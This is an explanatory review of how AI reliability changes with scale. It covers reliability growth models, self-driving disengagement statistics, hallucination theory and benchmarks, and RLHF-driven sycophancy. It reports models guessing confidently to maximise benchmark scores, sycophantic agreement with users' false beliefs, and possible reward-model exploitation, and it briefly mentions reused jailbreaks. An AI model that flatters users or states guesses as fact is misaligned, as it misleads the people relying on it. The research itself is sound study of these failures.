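Real language models seem to improve unevenly. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested whether models could follow an instruction and then several slightly altered versions of it. Larger models generally did better. Most models handled simple rephrasing well, but their robustness varied across the three kinds of alteration. Even GPT-5, the most reliable model tested, performed 18.3% worse on the altered prompts. Models of similar size from different companies also differed substantially, so size was not the only cause. These results fit a model with separate failure modes and separate exponents, but they don't include estimates of the exponents.

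### Where the analogy breaks down

The Department of Defense lists root-cause analysis among the essential elements of reliability growth. Developers can scale a model without this analysis, and it may not be possible for language models. According to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a human auditor can't judge whether a neural network is safe by reading its code. Such networks can also respond very differently to nearly identical inputs, so passing a retest on the exact prompt that failed is weak evidence that the failure mode is gone.

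Engineers can fix only the failure modes they have seen, but scaling a model doesn't depend on analyzing its failures, so it may make unseen modes rarer along with the rest. This is probably the best reason to count scale as a fix at all, though it also means that nobody can list what the fix has changed.

Developers usually train a larger model from scratch rather than modifying the smaller one, so every failure mode can change at once. Even the claim that two models share a failure mode is an inference from similar behavior. Classic reliability growth models assume much simpler conditions. The Jelinski–Moranda model, one of the earliest for software, assumes that all failures are equally likely, that testers use the program as customers will, and that programmers correct every fault instantly without adding a new one, according to *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*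 (2025). Even ordinary software fits these assumptions poorly, because programmers now often add code while testing continues, as *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) notes.

Some growth models do allow for harmful changes. *Reliability growth models*, from the University of St Andrews, describes one by Littlewood and Verrall in which a repair can introduce further errors and make the program less reliable. The equation for scaling can also allow for this if a mode is given a negative exponent. For example, a fourth mode could be added to the invented example, causing only 1 failure per 1,000 tasks in the smallest model but growing as S^0.2. At a scale of 10,000, it would cause 6.3 failures. The total would still have fallen by 79%, from 101 to 21.7, but this would be its lowest point, and further scaling would raise it. Entirely new modes,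 such as those that arrive with new capabilities, are harder to include because there is no rate in the smallest model to extrapolate from.

Adding up the modes also assumes that one doesn't cause another. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation of a self-driving car in which researchers injected errors into the modules that detect objects and locate the vehicle. An error in one module often led to errors in others, and models that treated the modules as independent fitted the data less well. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, can have the same problem, because an invented fact at one step can lead to a wrong action at the next.

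The inputs also change, because people tend to give a better model harder work. Its failure rate in use can therefore stay level while its rate on any fixed set of tasks falls. The National Academies panel that reviewed growth models for the Pentagon raised the possibility of using a separate growth curve for each environment, though it thought this might be somewhat extreme. The idea is less extreme for a general-purpose chatbot, because legal research, coding and casual conversation are very different test conditions.

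The analogy is weakest for deliberate attacks. Crow's model assumes that failures are independent, but people share a jailbreak that works and use it again. If the developer then trains the model to refuse it, attackers look for another, and the old test set no longer represents what they try. Old attacks may also work on a new model. The National Academies note that inputs designed to fool one neural network often work equally well on others trained on different data for similar tasks. A failure mode's average rate on a fixed set of attacks can therefore fall with scale without making a determined attacker's work much harder.

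### When to start a new growth curve

Weapons programs also change their tests and designs. The Department of Defense allows analysts to restart a growth curve only if the new test environment is so different that it introduces a new set of failure modes, or if the engineering effort has changed so much that it amounts to a totally new program.

Under this rule, the models in a ladder belong on one curve if they share a training recipe and are run on the same tests. A new generation with different data and post-training often counts as a new program. Giving a chatbot access to email is a clear case for a restart, because it makes new kinds of failure possible.

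Suppose the largest model in the invented example gains such tools, and they add 20 failures per 1,000 tasks. Its total rises from about 15 to about 35. On a single curve, scaling appears to have stopped working, even though each older failure mode is as rare as before. A separate curve for tool use lets the developer see both the earlier improvement and the new problem.

The rule also means that a developer whose failure rate has stopped falling can't justify starting a new curve just by giving the next model a new name. But frequent restarts, even justified ones, leave analysts with short records. If each generation of a model really is a new program, no long growth curve exists for language models, and forecasts about the next generation need another basis.

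### Growth models fitted to self-driving cars

The best field data on the reliability of AI come from self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every disengagement, when the car leaves autonomous mode because the technology fails or the human in the driver's seat has to take over. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) uses the reports of Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox for the two years from December 2017. These reports gave the date of each event, while earlier ones gave only monthly totals. The paper models each vehicle's disengagements as a Poisson process whose rate can change over time, and adjusts the rate for the miles the vehicle drove.

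Pan and colleagues returned to these 479 disengagements with a simpler model. For each company they added up the events in each month and assumed that the expected number was

miles driven × exp(α + βt),

where t is the month, α sets the company's starting rate and β its trend. A negative β means that disengagements per mile are falling. The ranges below are approximate 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors.

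| Company | Miles driven | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change per month | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.71 million | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 1.28 million | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 191,000 | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 98,000 | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Cruise and Pony AI improved. Zoox's trend was flat, but it drove so few miles that the data are also compatible with a steady improvement of 3% a month. Waymo had the lowest rate of the four and no clear trend. A standard Poisson analysis would have shown a slight improvement at Waymo, but Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as expected under a Poisson process. Once Pan and colleagues widened the standard error to allow for this, they could not distinguish the trend from zero. They recommend that a company in this position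 keep monitoring and not report progress.

The fits don't show why the rates fell. A company may have improved its software, moved its cars to easier routes or changed the mix of vehicles in its fleet. The model also has only one rate per company, so the 7% monthly fall in Cruise's rate could come from removing a few failure modes or from making all of them rarer.

Disengagements are also a doubtful measure of safety. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, call it wrong and potentially dangerous to use them that way, partly because companies would then have a reason to reduce disengagements instead of accidents. As a car improves, its safety driver may also trust it more and notice problems more slowly, so some of a fall in disengagements could come from drivers intervening less. Complaints from chatbot users may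 have the same weakness, since people who trust an answer are less likely to check it.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that growth models could serve a more modest purpose, helping companies plan their tests, if the companies check and correct the forecasts against later results. They fitted several models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, during which the company kept updating its software. They compared each model's forecasts with what happened next, instead of choosing one model in advance, and used the past errors to correct later forecasts, a technique known as recalibration. A later version of the work, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), confirms that recalibration can improve the predictions.

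A laboratory experiment by Faddi and colleagues, which Pan and colleagues summarize, comes a little closer to scale than software updates to a car do, because it followed a single neural network through repeated retraining. The network classified small images, some of which the researchers had altered to fool it. They counted its mistakes and fitted growth models that included the type and strength of the attacks. This information helped the models track how failures accumulated. But accuracy could fall during retraining before it recovered, so a round of retraining did not always improve the network.

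### The missing fit for language models

Nobody appears to have published a reliability growth model fitted to successive generations of a language model, or to a model ladder. The main obstacle is a lack of data. DR-AIR, Zheng and colleagues' public repository for AI reliability research, has the self-driving car records but nothing comparable on language model agents. Collections of AI incidents rarely record how much people used the system, which is needed to turn a count of failures into a rate. Pan and colleagues think existing reliability models would work for agents if developers logged each failure together with the number of tasks or tool calls, the model version and the tools in use.

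*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) comes nearest to showing a trend across generations. It plots several measures of agent reliability against the models' release dates. Many of the measures improved only marginally, even as the models became more capable. Reliability improved more on τ-bench, a closed simulation in which agents use a fixed set of tools, than on tasks in less predictable settings. The paper suggests that scaling alone is less likely to make agents reliable in open environments. However, plots against release date can't isolate the effect of scale.

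Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also applied reliability mathematics to language models, but they did not model growth. They estimated the reliability of four models for a given operational profile. Each model had an expected chance of about 80% to 87% of answering the next question correctly, and the chance of a run without failure fell sharply as the run grew longer. The models themselves did not change, so the decline comes from asking more questions and doesn't indicate whether a later version would do better.

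A similar formula can also describe two different things. The Goel–Okumoto model, a common growth model for software, has cumulative failures rising as a(1 − e^(−bt)) and leveling off as the faults run out. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) derives the same curve for a language model agent. At each step the agent finishes its task with probability μ, fails with probability ε, or carries on. The chance that it has succeeded within d steps is

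R(d) = μ/(μ + ε) × [1 − (1 − μ − ε)^d].

When both probabilities are small and failure is much less likely than success, this approaches the Goel–Okumoto curve. But here the curve describes one unchanging agent given more and more steps to finish. Nobody has fixed anything, so a good fit would not be evidence of reliability growth.

Even if researchers collect the right data, they will have to be careful about what they conclude from a fitted curve. Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that an equation is mathematically valid over a given period, that the curve fitted with it has a certain shape, and that the underlying failure process has that shape. The last claim needs its own evidence.

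One of Huynh's examples is an IBM record of 46 failures over 21 days. Huynh fitted a common growth model to the first 14 days, and the fitted failure rate rose throughout. When he extended the curve to day 21, it reached a turning point midway through the 15th day, after which the failure rate fell, as it does in reliability growth. That turning point lies outside the data used to fit the curve, so those data can't confirm it. The result also depended on the kind of model. Over the same 14 days, two of the four kinds Huynh tried had no turning point, one had a single turning point and one had two.

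Huynh then simulated 1,000 failure histories from known curves. The fitted curve had the wrong number of turning points in 355 of them. He also tested a statistical procedure for determining the number of turning points in the true curve. In 200 histories with a turning point near the boundary of the observation period, the procedure gave a single definite answer only 22 times, and 11 of those answers were wrong. These were deliberately hard cases for one procedure, so they don't imply that half of all conclusions about turning points are false. But a developer who wants to know whether a failure rate will level off just beyond its largest model faces a similarly hard case, usually with far fewer than 21 data points.

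## Hallucination as models grow

One theory explains why the hallucination rate might level off as models grow. Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model, which has had only its initial training on text, must get a minimum share of some facts wrong even if every statement in its training data is true. That minimum depends on how often the facts appear in the data, so adding parameters doesn't lower it. How many of these errors reach users depends on later training, which can teach a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong.

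### Why base models make things up

The proof compares writing text with an easier task, judging whether a given text is valid. It considers a set of plausible texts, of which |V| are valid and |E| contain errors. In the judging task, half the items come from the training data, which is all valid, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can be used to classify these items because it assigns a probability to every text. A text is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.

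Suppose the model gives an erroneous text a probability above that threshold. It then gets this item wrong on the test, and it will also write that text with a probability of more than 1/|E|. But the item makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, because errors fill half of it. Each mistake of this kind therefore counts at least twice as much in the model's own writing as it does in the test. After a correction for valid texts that the model rates as too unlikely, the result is

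error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the test − |V|/|E| − δ.

Both subtracted terms are usually small for facts such as birthdays. Each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so |V|/|E| is close to zero. The term δ measures calibration. It is the difference between the share of training text and the share of the model's own text to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold 1/|E|. Standard training pushes δ toward zero, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better by scaling those probabilities up or down.

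If true and false statements about a subject look exactly alike, the model can only guess on the test, so it gets half the items wrong. Its error rate when writing is then close to 100%, according to the formula.

The clearest case is a fact that appears only once in the training data. In a simplified setting where facts follow no pattern, a base model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

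Facts that appear once matter because they indicate how many facts are missing, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Crow's projection for weapons similarly estimates the combined rate of unseen failure modes from how fast new ones are still appearing.

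A small model may hallucinate more than this minimum, and a larger one can close the gap. But adding parameters doesn't change how often a fact appears in the training data. Adding data can change that, but new text brings new facts that appear only once, so the share of such facts doesn't necessarily fall. Kalai and colleagues also proved that, in the simplified setting, a calibrated model can come close to the minimum, and they cite later experiments that largely confirm the relationship.

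The theory also explains why other errors became rare. Base models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training data. Spelling and matching parentheses follow regular patterns, and OpenAI reports that errors in them disappear with scale.

Some errors occur because a model can't represent the pattern at all. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from only the previous two. The sentence "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence with "He" should continue with "his mind". A trigram model has only "out of" to go on in both cases, so across the two sentences it must be wrong at least half the time. More data would not have helped, but a model that uses the whole sentence can avoid the error.

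The theory explains invented references to books and articles less well. Authors and publishers mention most publications several times, so few should appear only once in the training data, yet false references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks may store titles less reliably than a database. If so, a larger model could get more titles right.

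### Why models guess instead of declining

The minimum applies to calibrated base models, and it doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, though it would be useless. A better model would answer only when it is likely to be right. This would make it poorly calibrated as a predictor of text, so it could hallucinate less often than the minimum.

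Developers have had little incentive to train such a model, because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing someone's birthday therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while declining to answer has none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. The tenth gave a little, but under its instructions a helpful answer with factual errors could still score higher than "I don't know".

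In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, the older o4-mini ranks slightly above gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, even though it gave almost three times as many false answers. Kalai and colleagues later ran o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on all 4,326 questions and got somewhat different results. They also ran both models with an added instruction to make their best guess, because only correct answers would earn credit.

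| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Adding the one-sentence instruction to the prompt raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by about 6 points and nearly quadrupled its false answers, to almost the same level as o4-mini's. The newer model therefore had about as many gaps in its knowledge as the older one. Its later training had made false answers much rarer under ordinary prompts but had not removed the mechanism that produces them.

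A test of larger models shows what is lost when they guess less. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and the system declined the question if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty for errors.

| Model | Correct | Correct with check | Wrong | Wrong with check |
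|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

For three of the models, the check removed about 68% of the wrong answers, close to the average effectiveness of a fix in weapons programs. For Claude Opus 4.5, it removed a third. The check also lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. But with a one-point penalty for wrong answers, it improved every model's score.

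Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it guesses. For example, if a wrong answer loses three points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. The four models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but at penalties of three and nine points, all of them still scored below zero without the check. They would have scored higher by declining every question.

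### A ceiling set by the question

Some questions don't contain enough information for anyone to answer them. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for such cases:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y).

X is the prompt and Y is the desired output. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone reads the prompt, measured in bits, and I(X;Y) is how much of that uncertainty the prompt removes. If there are eight equally likely answers, the uncertainty is three bits. A prompt that narrows them to two answers removes two of the three bits, so the ceiling is 2/3. The proof relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message can't add information to it. Majumdar's ceiling therefore applies to a model of any size.

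The gap to full reliability has two sources. One is information that exists but isn't in the prompt. For example, "Who won the World Cup?" has no single answer without a year, which a follow-up question would supply. The other is taste, as in creative writing, where no further information would settle which output is right. Majumdar argues that developers can in principle close the gap for factual questions, for instance by letting the model search a database.

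To illustrate the theory, Majumdar compared the best scores on published benchmarks with how close together the top five models' scores were. On mathematics benchmarks where these scores were close together, they were all near the maximum. On most writing benchmarks, they were close together but well below the maximum. Question-answering benchmarks were split, with models stuck below a perfect score on the more ambiguous ones. Close scores are only indirect evidence of a ceiling, because errors in a benchmark's answer key or similar training data across companies could also produce them.

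The theorem's ceiling on accuracy is less informative about how model size affects plain factual recall. The theorem assumes that a model can get missing information only from the prompt, but a model can also store facts in its parameters. The question "When was Einstein born?" doesn't contain the date, and models still answer it correctly. The ceiling fits ambiguous questions much better, but even there it limits only how often a model can be right. A model can still avoid being wrong by asking for clarification, such as which year the user means.

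### Errors within a long answer

The central claim of *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) is that bigger language models are less reliable. A short factual question gives a model only one chance to be wrong, but in a long answer an early mistake can also lead to later ones. Chakrabarti argues that this problem grows with model size.

Chakrabarti tested models of different sizes from three families: six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, three Llama models and two OLMo models. The models wrote long answers to factual prompts from three benchmarks, without a separate reasoning stage. A Claude model split each answer into claims and checked whether evidence supported them, using web search for two benchmarks and a fixed collection of pages for the third. Chakrabarti then estimated how the chance of an unsupported claim changed from the start to the end of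 an answer, allowing for some answers being worse than others throughout.

The table shows the results for Qwen3 on LongFact++, the largest of the benchmarks, with 401 topics. Chakrabarti reports the rate at the start and its relative rise, and the last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Parameters | Unsupported at start | Relative rise | Unsupported at end | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
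| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 71.8% | 8.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 38.3% | 48.5% | 56.9% | 18.6 |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49.4% | 22.9 |
| 8 billion | 21.2% | 96.6% | 41.7% | 20.5 |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34.1% | 15.4 |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28.1% | 17.0 |

On this benchmark, larger models hallucinated less throughout their answers. The 32-billion-parameter model had a lower rate of unsupported claims at the end of an answer, where it did worst, than the 1.7-billion-parameter model had at the start. The relative rise in this rate from the start to the end of an answer grew elevenfold, mainly because larger models started at a lower rate. In percentage points, the rise was largest for the 4-billion-parameter model.

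A model's starting rate of unsupported claims also limits how much that rate can rise in relative terms, because no rate can exceed 100%. On a benchmark of biographies, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model began with 90.1% of its claims unsupported, so its rate could rise by at most 11% in relative terms. The paper's headline result, that degradation grows by up to 39 times with scale, compares this model's relative rise of 5.8% with a rise of 229.6% in the 32-billion-parameter model.

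Chakrabarti's statistical fit uses log-odds, which avoid the problem of dividing by a small starting rate. On LongFact++, the odds of an unsupported claim rose over the course of an answer by a factor of about 1.5 for the smallest model, 2.7 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 3.1 for the largest. Larger models got worse faster by this measure, but most of the difference was among the three smallest models. On the biographies, the factors went up and down with no steady trend.

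The largest models' results on the other benchmarks support the paper's claim somewhat more. By the same calculation, 46% of the 32-billion-parameter model's claims at the end of its biographies were unsupported, against 36% for the 14-billion-parameter model. For people and things taken from real chatbot conversations, the figures were 85% and 70%. The samples were small, with 64 and 48 topics, so the margins of error are wide. Both models still had lower rates at the end of their answers than the smallest model did.

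Part of the rise within an answer may be unrelated to earlier mistakes, because a biography, for example, often begins with well-known facts and moves on to obscure ones. To examine the effect of earlier mistakes more directly, Chakrabarti compared claims that followed a supported claim with claims that followed an unsupported one. The figures below cover only answers that contained both kinds of claim, which partly controls for differences in topic difficulty.

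| Parameters | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

From the smallest model in the table to the largest, the rate of new errors fell by 61% and the rate of errors that followed another error fell by about 38%. The ratio of the second rate to the first rose because new errors fell faster. A sum of failure modes with different scaling exponents would produce this pattern even if no mode became more frequent.

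An intervention gives better evidence that an early error causes later ones. While a model was writing, Chakrabarti compared its probabilities for the next word with those of a larger model from the same family. When the two models' disagreement became large, Chakrabarti reduced how much it varied across candidate words and left its average unchanged. In six models from the three families, the best setting cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. The method isn't a practical fix because it needs the larger model to run alongside the smaller one, but it shows that models state many falsehoods they could have avoided without learning new facts.

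The study has other limits. Nobody has checked the Claude model's labels against human judgments, and the largest model tested is far smaller than those in commercial use. The tests also leave out reasoning, which lets a model check a claim before it answers, and agents, whose errors can accumulate over many actions.

### Accuracy and guessing in frontier models

Most tests of the largest commercial models use short questions. One of them, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures knowledge and guessing separately. It covers subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory and can decline to answer.

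The company defines the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined).

This is the share of questions a model gets wrong out of those it doesn't get right. It differs from the failure rate per question, but the two have a simple relationship:

wrong answers per question = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

According to OpenAI's figures for SimpleQA, o4-mini didn't give the right answer to 76% of questions, and it answered 99% of those wrongly rather than declining to answer. gpt-5-thinking-mini didn't give the right answer to 78% of questions, but it answered only 33% of those wrongly. The difference in their error rates comes almost entirely from how often each model declined to answer when it didn't give the right answer.

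Size mainly affects the first factor. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis reported that accuracy was strongly related to size among models with downloadable weights. The hallucination rate follows size much less closely. When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in November 2025, it found that Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, than larger versions of Kimi K2. Llama's accuracy was lower, but it guessed less often. All but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones.

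Some new generations of models hallucinate more than their predecessors, and others hallucinate less. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Partial or declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0 | 12.6 |
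| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8 | 9.0 |

The newer model gave about two more right answers per 100 questions and about two more wrong ones, so its net score didn't change. Claude Opus 5 shows a similar pattern. Artificial Analysis found in July 2026 that its accuracy was 7 points higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%, because it answered more often when uncertain.

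Google's Gemini, by contrast, hallucinated less in its newer version. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the new model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Figures from Artificial Analysis put its accuracy at 55%, almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro's 56%. That works out to about 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, with no gain in knowledge.

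The current leaders in accuracy and in avoiding false answers are also different models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that drops questions that had become too easy, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, whose name indicates just 1.7 billion parameters, is next at 8%.

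A model with a hallucination rate of 8% can't be wrong on more than 8% of all questions, however little it knows. The small model therefore gave fewer false answers than the most accurate model in the ranking. It presumably left most questions unanswered, so it would do badly if it were required to answer correctly.

The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves, because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model doesn't get right. Suppose a model gets 79 questions right and 12 wrong and declines 9. If a successor learns the answers to 5 of those 9 and is otherwise unchanged, it still gives 12 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate rises from 57% (12 of 21) to 75% (12 of 16). Wrong answers per question is the better measure for comparing failure rates.

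Artificial Analysis has adopted part of what Kalai and colleagues recommend. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this benchmark makes up 10% of its main ranking of models, and avoiding hallucination makes up another 5%. A developer who trains a model to guess more can therefore lose points in a widely watched ranking.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, Nature, 2024) had already raised the concern that larger models might guess more before this benchmark existed. According to Chakrabarti's summary, larger models became more capable yet gave confident wrong answers. The results for Gemini and for OpenAI's small models show that scale doesn't have to have this effect, since later training can reverse it.

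### Which hallucinations shrink with scale

Scaling is most effective against errors about regular patterns. A larger model can learn a spelling rule completely and then stop making mistakes with it. Errors about well-documented facts also become rarer, though more gradually. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models on LongFact++, the rate of unsupported claims at the start of an answer fell roughly as model size to the power −0.44. At the end of an answer, where obscure facts and the effects of earlier errors are more common, the exponent was only about −0.24. At these rates, a tenfold increase in parameters removes about 64% of the unsupported claims at the start of an answer and 42% at the end. These results come from one family of fairly small models, so they are a poor basis for forecasts about much larger ones.

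Errors about facts that appear only once in the training data are more like a flat failure mode. Once a model has learned all it can from its data, more parameters won't supply a missing birthday, but a search tool can if the date is published somewhere. One failure mode may even grow with scale. Chakrabarti cites 2022 work by Lin and colleagues in which larger models did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that models can get wrong by repeating human misconceptions.

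Guessing depends mainly on how developers train and score a model, and reducing it can cut false answers much faster than adding knowledge can. If Claude Fable 5.2 kept its accuracy of 79% and lowered its hallucination rate from 57% to 4%, its wrong answers would fall from 12 per 100 questions to fewer than 1. At its present hallucination rate, it would have to answer more than 98% of questions correctly to get the same result. In practice, a model that declines to answer more often also gives up some right answers, as the consistency check showed.

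Training a model to decline works only if some signal distinguishes its likely errors from its other answers. One common signal is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question several times. In Chakrabarti's Qwen3 tests, this signal was 28% to 34% weaker for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first one in an answer. There were also nearly four times as many of these follow-on claims as first ones. Once a model has written a false statement, it tends to stay consistent with it, so a check for inconsistent answers is more likely to miss the errors that follow.

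## Sycophancy as models grow

When a user suggests a wrong answer, larger models are usually more likely than small ones to still give the right one. But developers train their models on human ratings, and raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects a mistake. This training can make a model more sycophantic even as scale makes it less so, which is one reason studies of sycophancy and model size have had conflicting results.

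### How training can reward agreement

Developers train most chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices and score each answer. They then train the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

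Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this procedure makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief. If the starting model gives answer y to prompt x with probability π₀(y|x), and the reward model gives that answer a score of r(x,y), ideal training produces a model with the probabilities

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · e^(β·r(x,y)) / Z(x).

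Here β measures how hard the training pushes for reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Now let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The first theorem in the paper is that training changes the probability of agreement by

Cov(A, e^(β·r)) / Z(x),

where the covariance is over the starting model's own answers. In words, sycophancy rises if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the answers with high rewards, and falls if they are underrepresented.

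Equivalently, training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average of e^(β·r) over the agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over the rest. Suppose the starting model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, agreeing answers all score 1 and other answers all score 0. With a β of 1, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7 and the trained model agrees 40% of the time. With a β of 2, it agrees 65% of the time.

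A model that starts at 1% would reach only 2.7% with a β of 1. The same training therefore does much less damage, in percentage points, to a model that is already confident of the facts. This is one way scale can help, since larger models tend to know more.

When training optimizes weakly for the score, the average scores of agreeing answers and corrections determine whether sycophancy rises or falls. Under strong optimization, a few answers with extreme scores can reverse the direction. Suppose corrections all score 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and 1% score 10. The agreeing answers have the lower average, so sycophancy falls slightly when β, the strength of optimization, is 0.1. When β is 1, the rare answers that score 10 outweigh the rest and sycophancy rises sharply.

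The scores come from raters' choices, and training can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. In the standard reward model, the difference between two scores is the log-odds that raters prefer one answer to the other. If raters chose the agreeing answer over a correction in 60% of comparisons, it would score about 0.41 higher. With a β of 1, training would multiply the odds of agreement by 1.5. With a β of 5, it would multiply them by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and a model that initially agreed 20% of the time would end up agreeing about two thirds of the time.

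The same researchers tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. For each factual question, in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. A single round of training can therefore make some sycophantic failures rarer and others more common.

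### The proposed correction

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = r(x,y) − λ·A, with λ = max{0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)}.

The penalty is just large enough to cancel the amplification. In the example where agreeing answers score 1 and others score 0, λ is 1, which removes the advantage of agreeing. If the reward already favors corrections, λ is 0 and training is unchanged. The paper proves that, of all models no more sycophantic than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. It should therefore keep as much of RLHF's benefit as possible.

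But the correction only returns sycophancy to the starting model's rate. If that model agreed with mistaken users 20% of the time, the corrected one will too. The penalty also requires a detector that can recognize agreement with a false belief during training. Agreement is often implicit, and a model trained to earn reward may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The researchers did not test their penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a simpler one reduced sycophancy.

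### How strongly raters prefer agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Meta researchers Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) questioned how much of the problem comes from the raters. They examined three sets of human ratings, using a language model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and judge whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

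| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

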